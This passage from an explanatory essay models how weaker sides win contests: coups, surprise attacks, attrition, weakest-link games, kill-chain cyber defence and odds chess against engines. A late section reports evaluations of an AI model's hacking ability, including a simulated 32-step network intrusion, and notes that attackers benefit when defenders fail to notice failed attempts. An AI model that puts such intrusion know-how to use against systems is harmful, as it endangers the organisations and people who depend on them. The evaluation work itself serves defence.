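Luttwak now thinks that coup plotters gain little by seizing "the radio station", partly because even a very small country may have a dozen broadcasters. In July 2016, Turkish plotters forced a presenter on the state channel to read their statement, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared on a private channel by video call and urged people to take to the streets. The coup attempt had collapsed by the next day.

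Controlling a broadcaster is also not enough if the message is unconvincing. In December 2025, soldiers in Benin announced on state television that they had removed President Patrice Talon. Loyal troops defeated them within hours, with help from Nigerian aircraft. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* describes Singh's account of the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991. The plotters controlled national television, but its evening news showed Boris Yeltsin standing on a tank and calling for resistance. At the plotters' press conference, viewers could see their leader's hands shaking.

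### How often do coups succeed?

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) became a standard list of coups. It covers illegal and open attempts by the military or other members of the state elite to remove the head of government. An attempt counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The list kept by the Cline Center at the University of Illinois uses a broader definition and starts in 1945.

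| Data | Successful | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne, 1950–2010 | 227 | 230 | 49.7% |
| Powell and Thyne, 1950–2024 | 245 | 246 | 49.9% |
| Cline Center, 1945–early 2026 | 472 | 408 | 53.6% |

The second row comes from *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* and *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, two studies that use later versions of the Powell and Thyne data. The third comes from the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*.

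Two coups succeeded in late 2025, and the attempt in Benin failed. In October an elite army unit in Madagascar sided with protesters, other forces followed, and the unit's colonel took power within days. Officers in Guinea-Bissau seized power in November. Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 before coding its outcome, and they expect to change the data substantially in their next update.

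A coup's success depends heavily on the plotters' rank. In Singh's data, coups led by the most senior officers succeeded about two thirds of the time, those led by middle-ranking officers about four times in ten, and those led by junior officers and ordinary soldiers fewer than three times in ten. Singh argues that generals succeed more often because they can shape expectations more easily. They can call meetings and issue orders through the normal chain of command, while a sergeant has to capture a broadcaster to reach the whole army. A reviewer in Australian Outlook objects that senior officers may simply control more force, which would fit the success rates equally well.

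The success rate near one half covers only coups that were attempted, so a typical group of discontented officers may have a lower chance. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* points out that failed plotters face prison, exile or death, so they act only when they have some assurance of success. Its data include only 491 attempts in more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year). Suppose 1,000 groups of officers consider a coup, of which 900 have a 5% chance of success and 100 have a 50% chance. If only those 100 act, about half of all attempts succeed, although the average chance across all 1,000 groups is 9.5%.

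The Cline Center also lists 281 conspiracies that never led to an attempt. If these count as failures, the success rate in its data falls from 54% to 41%. Including undiscovered conspiracies would presumably lower it further.

### When to use a surprise

Plotters usually get one chance to surprise a government, and many of a country's secrets can also usually be used only once. If a country reads its enemy's codes and acts on what it learns, the enemy may change the codes. Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, asks when a government should use such a secret and when it should save it for something more important. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapt his model to secret flaws in computer systems.

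In the simplest case, the surprise works only once. Each year the government sees how much is at stake and uses the surprise if the stakes reach a threshold. (Axelrod's "stakes" are what the government can gain, unlike the stake a gambler can lose.) Let q be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, and G their average size when they do. Let P be the chance that an unused secret still works a year later, and let a gain next year be worth w times as much as the same gain now. The value V of the secret then satisfies

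V = qG + (1 − q)wPV,

because the government either uses it now or keeps whatever value survives. Solving for V gives

V = qG/(1 − wP(1 − q)).

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the choice by setting each year's stakes with the roll of a fair six-sided die. With w = 0.9, a secret that works once has the following values.

| Use it when the stakes are at least | Value if P = 0.8 | Value if P = 1 |
|---|---|---|
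| 1 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 3.79 | 3.92 |
| 3 | 3.95 | 4.29 |
| 4 | 3.91 | 4.55 |
| 5 | 3.53 | 4.58 |
| 6 | 2.50 | 4.00 |

The government should use the secret when the stakes are 3 or more if the enemy has a one in five chance of discovering it each year, but should wait for stakes of 5 or 6 if the enemy has no chance of discovering it.

Waiting is more valuable when a few crises matter far more than the rest. Suppose the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With P = 0.8, the government should now wait for a stake of 16 or 32, although about 29% of such secrets will stop working before it can use them. Britain waited in this way during the Second World War. It controlled Germany's spies in Britain for years and let them send much accurate information. In 1944 it used them to mislead Germany about where the Allies would land.

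The model implies that an opponent saving its best surprises will behave predictably in small crises, so a defending government may become most confident in its forecasts just before they fail. Axelrod gives this warning too, and adds that better observation technology may increase the potential for surprise. This is the problem of rare, very large events again, made harder because an opponent chooses when they happen.

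### What surprise achieves

*Stratagem* (Whaley, 1969) studied more than 160 military operations from 1914 to 1968 and compared attacks that surprised the defender with attacks that did not. The results for operations after the First World War were as follows.

| Result for the attacker | With surprise | Without surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Much better than planned | 18 | 1 |
| About as planned | 28 | 4 |
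| Below expectations | 17 | 9 |
| Defeat | 4 | 20 |

Attackers lost 6% of the battles in which they achieved surprise and 59% of those in which they did not. Superior numbers do not explain the difference, because the attackers who achieved surprise had on average only 1.0 to 1.4 times as many troops as the defenders, depending on the battle's outcome. Leaving out the most extreme tenth of cases, surprised defenders lost 5.3 men for each man the attackers lost, while other defenders lost 1.1.

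The degree of surprise mattered as well. *Tactical Military Deception* (Van Vleet, 1985) summarises a version of Whaley's data in which the attacker did far better than expected in 34% of battles that began with intense surprise, 19% with moderate surprise and 2% with none.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect. Whaley looked for surprise in military histories, and his battles without it are not a random sample. He also explains in the 2007 edition that he treated lopsided casualties and unexpected results as clues that surprise or deception had occurred, so a battle that went unusually well for the attacker was more likely to count as a surprise. Work on a related claim shows how much the choice of battles can matter. Earlier estimates had put the share of operations involving deception above 80%, but Skeffington's random sample of 40 battles, in *Military Deception in Focus*, put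 it at 30–53%.

Surprise attacks usually begin well. In nearly all the cases Betts (1982) examines in *Surprise Attack*, the attacker made large gains in the first days. These cases include the German offensives of 1940 and 1941, Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab–Israeli wars. Betts finds that the victims had plenty of warning. Stalin, for example, received many reports of German plans but believed he could avoid an attack by doing nothing provocative.

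False alarms make warnings harder to believe. In Whaley's data, false alarms preceded 17 of 102 surprises but 3 of 61 operations without surprise. In at least five of those 17 cases, at least some of the warnings had been genuine, but the attacker then postponed the attack. Some of the best spies of the Second World War lost credibility this way shortly before they were proved right.

Surprise appeals most to the weaker side. Wirtz, in *Theory of Surprise*, argues that it briefly removes the opponent from the contest, letting the attacker do things an alert enemy would easily prevent. The stronger side has less need to gamble because it can wear its opponent down. It may also dismiss a plan as too reckless for anyone to try, which makes the plan more likely to work. In gambling terms, surprise is a form of bold play, and leaders who are losing have a further reason to try it if they are gambling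 for political survival. Wirtz nonetheless concludes that those who rely on surprise may win a battle but rarely win the war.

### How much must the first blow destroy?

The gambler's ruin model roughly illustrates why a successful surprise attack may not be enough. Suppose two countries can each absorb 20 net losses, and the weaker one wins each engagement with probability 0.45. Without a surprise attack, it would win the war about 2% of the time. The table shows its chances if it first inflicts some of those 20 losses on its opponent without suffering any itself.

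| Share of the stronger side's stake destroyed | Weaker side wins the war |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Half | 13% |
| Three quarters | 36% |
| Nine tenths | 67% |

A first strike that destroys half of the stronger side's capacity to fight would be a spectacular success by historical standards, but in the model the weaker side would still lose about seven times out of eight. The model leaves out reinforcements, which would reduce the weaker side's chances further, and lasting damage to the stronger side's ability to win later engagements, which would increase them.

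On the morning of 5 June 1967, Israeli aircraft attacked Egypt's air bases and destroyed about 300 planes, most of the Egyptian air force. The Egyptian army in the Sinai desert had to fight without air cover, and Israel defeated Egypt, Jordan and Syria in six days. Whaley notes that the daily casualty rate was high, but total casualties were far lower than expected because the war ended so quickly. The victory did not end the wider conflict, and Egypt rebuilt its forces with Soviet help and launched a surprise attack in 1973.

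The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 sank or damaged eight American battleships. But the aircraft carriers were at sea, the fuel stores and repair yards survived, and six of the battleships later returned to service. American factories were beyond Japan's reach, and over the war they built more than four times as many aircraft as Japanese factories did. The attack also made Americans more willing to fight, and only one member of Congress voted against declaring war. Wirtz points out that Japan needed surprise again at Midway six months later and didn't get it. American intelligence had discovered the plan, and Japan lost four carriers.

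Germany used strategic surprise against Poland, Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium, France and Yugoslavia between 1939 and 1941, and defeated each within about two months. Its invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941, Operation Barbarossa, was even more destructive at first, and Germany captured about three million Soviet soldiers by the end of the year. But the Soviet Union had room to retreat, moved many factories east and kept raising new divisions. Whaley puts German deaths on the Eastern Front at 3 to 3.5 million and Soviet deaths at perhaps 12 to 13.6 million. Germany inflicted about four times as many deaths as it suffered there and still lost, because the Soviet Union had much larger reserves.

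In February 2022, Russia tried to capture Kyiv within days. Ukraine had moved many of its aircraft and air defences before the first missiles landed, and its troops stopped Russia from flying reinforcements into an airport near the capital. Russian forces left the Kyiv region by early April, and more than three years later the two countries were still fighting.

Recent opening strikes have achieved surprise but had limited effects. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used drones hidden in trucks to hit bombers at air bases deep inside Russia. It had spent about 18 months preparing the operation and, as in Axelrod's model, could not easily repeat it, but the war continued. Twelve days later Israel killed many of Iran's senior commanders in the first hours of an air campaign. Iran replaced them and fired hundreds of ballistic missiles before a ceasefire on 24 June. In January 2026 American forces captured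 President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela in a night raid on Caracas, but his vice-president took over and most of his government stayed in place.

### Attrition

The historian Cathal Nolan argues in *The Allure of Battle* (2017) that most wars between great powers were decided by attrition, in which the losing side ran out of soldiers, weapons, money or the will to continue. Commanders repeatedly hoped to avoid a war of attrition by winning one brilliant victory, and historians have encouraged them by writing about battles as if they settled wars. Hannibal destroyed a Roman army at Cannae in 216 BC, for example, but Rome raised new armies and won the war 14 years later.

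Nolan's account fits the mathematics of long contests. A war of attrition contains many battles, and the side with more people and factories can absorb more defeats while its average advantage builds up. But the battles are not independent, because the same generals, weapons and supply systems affect many of them. Hundreds of battles may therefore be equivalent to far fewer independent ones, and a better weapon or an important new ally can change the odds in all later battles.

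Some great-power wars did end quickly. Prussia defeated Austria in seven weeks in 1866, and Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940. Nolan would reply that Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States went on to exhaust Germany, so the fall of France decided only one part of a longer war. This is reasonable, but the evidence for attrition then depends partly on where a historian draws the boundaries of a war. If Germany's defeat of France counts as a separate war, a few early moves decided it.

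### Why do weaker countries win long wars?

The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan, even though attrition should favour the side with more resources. Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) examines about 200 conflicts from 1800 to 1998 in which one side had far greater military strength and population. The weaker side won about 29% of them, and its share of wins rose from 12% in the first half of the nineteenth century to 55% after 1950.

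Andrew Mack proposed an explanation in 1975 in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*. The weaker side is often fighting for survival, while the stronger side could lose the war and remain safe at home. As casualties and spending rise, the stronger side's citizens and politicians become less willing to continue, so it can give up first even after winning nearly every battle.

A country's stake is therefore the amount it is willing to lose, which may be a small part of what it owns. If it will tolerate only a few net losses, it can be favoured in every engagement and still be more likely to lose the war than win it. About 58,000 Americans died in Vietnam, while their communist opponents kept fighting despite losing around a million soldiers, by the Vietnamese government's count.

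Arreguín-Toft accepts that will matters but doubts that it explains the pattern. Strong countries sometimes care a lot about small wars, and dictatorships that can ignore public opinion lose them too. He argues that the result depends on how the two sides' strategies interact. When both sides fight directly, with regular armies, or both fight indirectly, the stronger side wins 76% of the time. When they use opposite approaches, such as a regular army against guerrillas, the weaker side wins 63% of the time. Guerrillas avoid the battles they would lose, which prolongs the war and gives the stronger side time to tire of it.

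The two explanations can both be right, since a guerrilla strategy works largely by exploiting unequal will. Selection also affects the data, as it does for coups. A weak country that expects to lose can often give in to a threat without fighting, so those that fight are probably more determined or better placed than average. The 29% success rate covers only weak countries that chose to resist or had no choice, and a weak country picked at random would probably do worse.

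### What makes a conflict short?

A conflict can end after a few moves if the first blow removes the other side's means of reply, as Israel's strikes on Egypt's air bases did in June 1967. This is easier against a government that depends on one capital or a few air bases than against one that can retreat and rebuild. In September 1870 Prussia captured the French emperor Napoleon III and a whole army at Sedan, but a new French government formed in Paris and fought on for almost five months.

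The other condition is that bystanders join the apparent winner, as soldiers do in Singh's account of coups. In 1806 Napoleon beat the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt, ending a century of Prussian military dominance in one day, according to War on the Rocks. Much of the damage came afterwards, when the commanders of several strong fortresses surrendered almost without a fight. At Stettin, a garrison of about 5,000 surrendered to a few hundred French cavalry.

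Afghanistan's government collapsed in a similar way in August 2021. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August, nine days after taking their first provincial capital. Many soldiers and local leaders had surrendered or made deals because they expected the government to fall. Ukraine's leaders prevented such a collapse in 2022. On the second evening of the invasion, President Volodymyr Zelensky filmed himself with his closest colleagues in central Kyiv to show that they had not fled. The video served the same purpose as a plotter's broadcast, since it gave Ukrainians a reason to expect that others would resist.

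Soldiers in a coup have reason to back the likely winner, because they may be shot if they back the loser. Countries outside a war often join the weaker side instead, because a neighbour that becomes too powerful may attack them next. Several coalitions formed against Napoleon for this reason, and each brought new armies against him after he had won battles that looked decisive.

A long conflict can also end suddenly, like a coup. The Syrian civil war began in 2011, and its front lines barely moved for several years before November 2024. That month, rebels launched an offensive and captured Aleppo in a few days. Army units farther south began to abandon their positions, and President Bashar al-Assad fled the country on 8 December, 11 days after the offensive began.

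## Which side must win every round in repeated attack and defence?

On 12 October 1984 the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA), which was fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland, bombed the Brighton hotel where Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and her cabinet were staying. The bomb killed five people but left Thatcher unhurt. Later that morning, according to TheJournal.ie, the IRA claimed responsibility and warned her that "we only have to be lucky once", while "you will have to be lucky always".

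That wording appears in Mac Eoin's *IRA bombs British Cabinet in Brighton*, published in the republican movement's newspaper, and in the Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document*. Other versions are less reliable, such as the one quoted in *Suicide Terrorism and the Weakest Link* (Arce, Kovenock and Roberson, 2009), which reverses the order of the two sentences.

### Lucky once

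If each attack succeeds with probability s and the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of n attacks succeeds is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

An attack with a 1% chance of success therefore has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 tries. The defender loses the whole contest by losing one event, so extra events help the attacker, even though the defender has a 0.99 chance of winning each one. That is an edge of 0.49, far larger than any in professional sport, and it would make defeat almost impossible in a best-of-n contest. To keep the risk over 100 attacks below 5%, the defender must stop all but about one in 1,950 attacks.

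The calculation can mislead if the attacks are not independent. If 1% of buildings have a faulty lock and a burglar tries the same door 100 times, the chance of getting in is still 1%.

The attacker may also get only a few attempts. Thatcher had to be lucky only while she was in office and the IRA could still reach her. McIntyre (2024) notes that the only British prime minister ever killed in office was Spencer Perceval, in 1812. The IRA attacked Downing Street in 1991, when John Major was prime minister, and again failed to kill the prime minister.

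### Chains of required steps

An attack often has several steps that must all work, so the attacker becomes the side that has to be lucky every time. If an attack needs ten steps and each is 90% likely to succeed, the whole attack succeeds about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). To succeed half the time, the attacker needs about a 93% chance at each step.

Small changes in the reliability of each step greatly change the chance of completing a long chain. With 32 steps, an attacker who succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the chain 3% of the time. At 96% per step, the chance of completing it is 27%, and at 99% it is 72%.

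### Success before the campaign ends

A failed attempt may also stop the attacker from trying again. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 4% chance of ending the campaign, perhaps because the police catch the attackers. The other 95% of attempts change nothing. If s is the chance of success, c is the chance that the campaign ends, and P is the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding, then

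P = s + (1 − s − c)P,

because after an attempt that changes nothing the attacker is back where it started. Solving for P gives

P = s/(s + c).

The attacker succeeds first only 20% of the time, even with no limit on the number of attempts. The campaign lasts 20 attempts on average. If c, the chance that an attempt ends the campaign, fell to 1%, the attacker's chance of succeeding first would rise to 50%, and at 0.1% it would be 91%. An attacker who can keep trying is the favourite only if each attempt is more likely to succeed than to end the campaign.

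The next table combines the three calculations. Each row gives the chance that one complete attempt succeeds, and the last row covers the ten-step attack.

| One attempt succeeds | No failures end the campaign | 1% of failures do | 10% do | 50% do | All do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 100% | 92% | 53% | 18% | 10% |
| 35% | 100% | 98% | 84% | 52% | 35% |

An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt can be almost certain to win or almost certain to lose, depending on what happens after a failure. A failure can end the campaign only if the defender notices it and can stop the attacker from trying again. Both usually happen in a coup, because the attempt is public and the plotters are imprisoned or killed. After the Brighton bombing, police work led to the bomber's arrest and imprisonment, the Irish Examiner reports, but the IRA had other members and fought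 on for another decade.

How often the defender notices failures also matters within a single attempt. Suppose the attacker in the ten-step example can repeat a failed step until the defender notices a failure and shuts the attack down. The attack succeeds 35% of the time if the defender notices every failed step, 58% if it notices half of them and 90% if it notices a tenth.

A defender who notices a failed attempt but cannot catch the attacker may still learn from it. If the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and the defender's improvements cut that chance by a tenth after each failure, the chance that any attempt ever succeeds is less than 10%, even if the attempts never end. The attacker may also learn, so the result depends on who learns faster.

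### The defender's dilemma

In computer security, the "defender's dilemma" is the idea that defenders must close every gap in a system while an intruder needs to find only one. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin dispute this in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011). They worked at Lockheed Martin, an American defence contractor that skilled intruders attacked repeatedly, often over several years.

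"Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense" divides an intrusion into seven stages, from choosing a target to taking the action the intruder came for, and calls the sequence a kill chain. The intruder must get through every stage, so the defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. The paper also argues that repeated attempts put the intruder at a disadvantage. Developing new tools for every attempt is expensive, so intruders reuse some, and a defender who has studied one attempt can recognise the next.

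Their paper illustrates this with three attempts by the same intruder over seven months. The defenders block the first attempt at an early stage and, by analysing it, discover a previously unknown software flaw. In the second attempt, the intruder changes the early stages and gets past the earlier defences, but uses the same flaw. By the third attempt, the defenders have protection at most stages. If they had blocked the first attempt without studying it, they might have missed the second.

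The dilemma and the kill chain describe different parts of the same problem. A system has many routes in, and the defender must stop the intruder on all of them, but can do so at any stage of each route. Suppose there are 20 routes, each with seven stages, and the defence at each stage stops an intruder half the time. An intruder who tries every route once gets through about 15% of the time. If each route had only one such defence, the intruder would almost certainly get in.

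This calculation assumes that the defences fail independently, which may not be true. An intruder with a real employee's password, for example, may look legitimate at several stages. In 2011, Lockheed Martin found an intruder who was using valid credentials, but its staff at first took the activity for that of a new colleague, according to Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013). Steve Adegbite, the company's director of cybersecurity, said they almost missed it.

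Hutchins and colleagues conclude that intruders have no inherent advantage over defenders. Their reasoning supports the narrower claim that defenders can overcome the dilemma if they notice intrusions and adapt faster than the intruders do. An organisation that keeps poor records of its network activity gets little benefit from the kill chain, because it may never learn of an attempt.

### Weakest-link contests

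Economists study the same problem as a weakest-link contest, in which the defender must hold every point and the attacker needs to break only one. Jack Hirshleifer introduced the term in 1983 with the example of a circular island where each resident builds part of the sea wall. The lowest part determines how well the wall protects the whole island.

In the formal version, there are n targets. The attacker spends aᵢ on target i and the defender spends dᵢ. Winning is worth A to the attacker and D to the defender, and both lose whatever they spend. If hᵢ is the chance that the defender holds target i, the two sides' average payoffs are

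- defender: h₁h₂…hₙD − (d₁ + … + dₙ)
- attacker: (1 − h₁h₂…hₙ)A − (a₁ + … + aₙ).

The best strategy depends on how spending affects each hᵢ. In *Asymmetric Conflict*, Clark and Konrad (2007) treat each target as a lottery, which the defender wins with probability dᵢ/(aᵢ + dᵢ), its share of the spending there. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its plan alone, the attacker divides its spending equally among the targets. If D is at least (n − 1)A, the defender does the same and holds each target with probability D/(A + D).

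Suppose a defender must hold all four targets to win, and values winning five times as much as the attacker does. The defender spends five times as much at every target and holds each one 83% of the time. It holds all four only 48% of the time, so the attacker is slightly more likely to win despite being much weaker at every target. With more than six targets, the defender's average payoff falls to zero and it sometimes gives up without spending anything.

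Dan Kovenock and Brian Roberson assume instead that whoever spends more on a target always wins it. The attacker should then attack at most one target, chosen at random, with an unpredictable amount of force. The defender should either protect every target, also with unpredictable amounts of force, or protect none. When the defender's prize is large enough, the attacker sometimes doesn't attack.

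Real attackers may therefore concentrate on one target even when they have the resources to attack several. They can also stay quiet for long periods without any change in their aims or resources, so a long quiet period is weak evidence that a threat has gone away.

### Laboratory experiments

Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018) tested both versions on 96 students at Purdue University in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*. Each contest had four targets, with a prize of 200 tokens for the defender and 40 or 80 for the attacker. Players met a new opponent each round and changed roles halfway through each set of 20 rounds. The predictions below follow from the two equilibria.

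| Rule at each target | Attacker's prize | Attacker should win | Attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 40 | 52% | 51% |
| Lottery | 80 | 74% | 68% |
| Higher spender wins | 40 | 40% | 33% |
| Higher spender wins | 80 | 69% | 68% |

The attackers won about as often as predicted, but under the lottery rule they often attacked fewer targets than the theory recommends. They should have attacked all four, yet in more than half of rounds they attacked at most one. Under the rule that the higher spender wins a target, they attacked at most one in 81–89% of rounds, as the theory recommends. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that people naturally concentrate on the one target they need.

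Concentrating on one target may have reduced the attackers' earnings. If rounds with extreme overspending are left out, lottery attackers with the smaller prize would have earned an average of 3.8 tokens by attacking one target and 6.7 by attacking all four. The difference almost disappears when those rounds are included, so the experiment is weak evidence that concentrating was a mistake.

In that experiment all the attacks happened at once. Deck and Sheremeta (2012), in *Fight or Flight?*, studied a siege, in which the attacks come one after another and the side that spends more wins each battle. The defender must win every battle, and the attacker's prize is always 50 tokens.

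The theory works backwards from the last battle. If the defender's prize is D and the attacker's is A, a defender who reaches the last battle can expect to gain D − A. Winning the battle before that is therefore worth only D − A, and the defender can expect to gain D − 2A. Each further battle takes away another A. If there are so many battles that nothing is left to gain, the defender should surrender at once.

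| Battles | Defender's prize | Defender should win | Defender won | Defender's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 150 | 31% | 41% | −6.7 |
| 3 | 100 | 0% | 29% | −7.5 |
| 4 | 150 | 0% | 27% | −17.4 |

An extra battle helped the attacker, as predicted. But when the theory predicted that defenders would surrender by spending nothing, they did so less than 5% of the time. Their resistance often succeeded, though on average they spent more than they won. It also hurt the attackers, who averaged gains of 11.6 tokens in three battles and 3.2 in four, compared with the almost 50 they should have gained against a defender who surrendered. A reputation for fighting at a loss could therefore benefit defenders if attackers can choose their targets. The experiment couldn't test this, because players were anonymous and changed opponents after every contest.

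Both sides also spent more as the siege neared its end, although the theory predicts that attacks will weaken. In nearly half of the contests that lasted at least three battles, the attacker's largest attack was at least ten times the size of the second largest.

Deck and Sheremeta ask why attacks are not more common in real life if long contests favour attackers so strongly. One answer is that the siege game leaves out the main danger to an attacker. In the game, an attacker that fails loses only what it spent on that attack and always goes on to the next battle.

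### When both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, find that making a contest larger often favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

One of their models concerns software flaws. A program has N flaws, and the attacker and defender search for them independently. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. If the attacker finds a flaws and the defender finds d, the average number that only the attacker knows is

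a(1 − d/N).

Suppose there are 100 flaws. If each side finds ten, the attacker can still use about nine of those it found. If each finds 50, the number rises to 25. If each finds 90, it falls back to nine, and if both find all 100, it is zero. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, but eventually the defender has found so many that few are left to exploit.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of invasions. A small defending army leaves gaps that an attacker can break through, while a large enough one can defend the whole border. In 1940 Germany avoided the Maginot Line, a chain of French fortifications, by invading through Belgium. France had not extended the line along its Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

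Which side must win every round depends on whether the defender can cover every point. A ship probably could not launch enough missiles to block every path an incoming missile might take. Suppose it fires two missiles at each incoming one, and each has an 80% chance of stopping it, so 4% get through. If all of those hit, an attack with ten missiles scores at least one hit 34% of the time. An attack with 100 does so 98% of the time, even though the ship fires ten times as many missiles in defence.

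The software model is less reassuring if a single flaw is enough for the attacker to win. With 100 flaws, a defender who finds 99 has missed one, and an attacker who also finds 99 has a 99% chance of having found that one. The average number of usable flaws starts to fall once each side has found half, but the attacker's chance of having at least one usable flaw stays close to 100% until the defender has found every flaw. So defences at later stages of an attack still matter even when software has very few flaws.

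The model covers a single round and assumes that no new flaws appear, but programmers add new ones all the time. If both sides use similar tools, however, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the later advantage to defence depends on companies spending money on it. If the attacker finds 90 of the 100 flaws and the defender only ten, 81 remain usable. Heavy spending on defence may end the campaign by making it unprofitable. In the model in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), the attacker responds to rising defence spending by spending more, then less, and finally gives up.

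### Claude Mythos Preview

AI is now helping both sides find and exploit more flaws. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) calls this differential access, which means giving defenders a capability before attackers can get it.

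Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence. On tests that mostly measure the ability to exploit flaws, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Its successor, Mythos 5, was modestly better.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 major organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the increase may partly reflect a much larger search. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money.

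The new AI model helped the maintainers of curl much less. People and AI tools had already checked this widely used code library very thoroughly, and the new model reported only one minor flaw and four false alarms. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts this result for software whose defenders have already found nearly every flaw, though the AI model may also have missed flaws that nobody has found yet.

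In the model, the value of a head start depends on how defenders use it. Suppose attackers know ten of a program's 100 flaws. If early access lets the defender find 50 flaws instead of ten, the number attackers can use falls from nine to five. But if attackers later get similar tools and find 50 themselves, they can use 25 unless the defender has kept searching. To cut that number back to five, the defender must find 90. The defender must also get the fixes installed on customers' computers, and Epoch AI expects that wide access to such AI models would require much faster patching.

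Finding and exploiting a flaw is only part of an attack. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model on a simulated company network. Capturing the network requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. No earlier model had completed them all. If all the steps are equally hard, a 30% success rate corresponds to about 96% reliability at each step.

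The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. An attacker with a 30% chance per attempt would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts if nobody noticed its failures, but only a 30% chance if the first failure ended the campaign. The institute plans further tests on networks with active monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack.

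## What do games between humans and stronger machines show?

The best programs for chess, Go and poker now play better than any person. Games against them are useful for studying upsets because the rules stay the same, every game has a clear result, and ratings measure the gap in skill. In chess the human can also start with extra material, which shows how large a head start a weaker player needs to make up for the gap.

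### An amateur against Stockfish

Chess players call a handicap of missing pieces "odds", so at queen odds the stronger player starts without a queen. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tested how much extra material he needed to beat Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess programs. He estimates his own rating at about 1100 and the program's at 3549. In an ordinary game, those ratings would give him about one chance in 1.3 million.

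| Stockfish starts without | Games | titotal's results |
|---|---|---|
| A queen | 10 | 9 wins |
| Two bishops | 4 | 2 wins |
| A rook | about 50 | 1 win |
| A knight | a few | no wins |

When Stockfish played at queen odds, meaning it started without its queen, titotal tried to avoid blunders and exchanged pieces whenever he could. Chess players usually count a queen as nine points, a rook as five, a bishop or knight as three and a pawn as one. By that count, he started with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, or 30% more. If each side then loses both bishops and both knights, he has 27 points to Stockfish's 18, or 50% more. Exchanges also leave Stockfish with fewer pieces for setting traps.

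titotal found rook odds far harder than two-bishop odds, although by the usual count a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops. He explains that a rook is stuck in the corner for much of the game, so in the opening he was playing Stockfish on practically equal terms. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman estimates that at the start of a game a knight is worth about 3 pawns, a bishop 3.5, a rook 4 and a queen 8. By those values, a rook is worth about 3 pawns less than two bishops, which fits titotal's results much better.

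Extra material is also worth less to a player who can't use it. In a passage titotal quotes, Kaufman estimates that a knight is worth around 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is near international master level (the title below grandmaster), but perhaps 50 points for an average eight-year-old. Young beginners lose pieces so often that starting with an extra one makes little difference.

### Programs trained for odds

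Stockfish normally chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best reply. When it starts a queen down, it evaluates almost every line as lost, so it has little basis for choosing the lines in which a person is likely to go wrong. Volunteers have trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, to choose those lines. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, Kaufman describes how the volunteers generate 100,000 to 500,000 games in which Leela plays against a network that imitates human moves.

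*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) shows how much the assumption about the opponent matters. It compares two ways of choosing moves at queen odds against the same opponent. The standard search keeps improving its prediction of the opponent's replies as it examines more positions. Joshi's version stops improving that prediction after a set number of looks but keeps searching for its own best moves, so its predictions still include human-like mistakes.

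| Positions examined per move | Wins with standard search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Examining more positions with the standard search eventually made the program worse at odds chess, because it rejected traps that a perfect opponent would avoid. Joshi reports that his method raised the Leela programs' ratings against people online by about 150 points.

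The next table gives Leela's share of the points, counting a draw as half a point. The first number under "Human's time" is the minutes for the whole game, and the second is the seconds added after each move.

| Date | Leela's handicap | Human's time | Opponents | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Knight | 3 + 2 | David Navara | 25% of 6 games |
| December 2024 | Knight | 3 + 2 | Awonder Liang | 80% of 10 |
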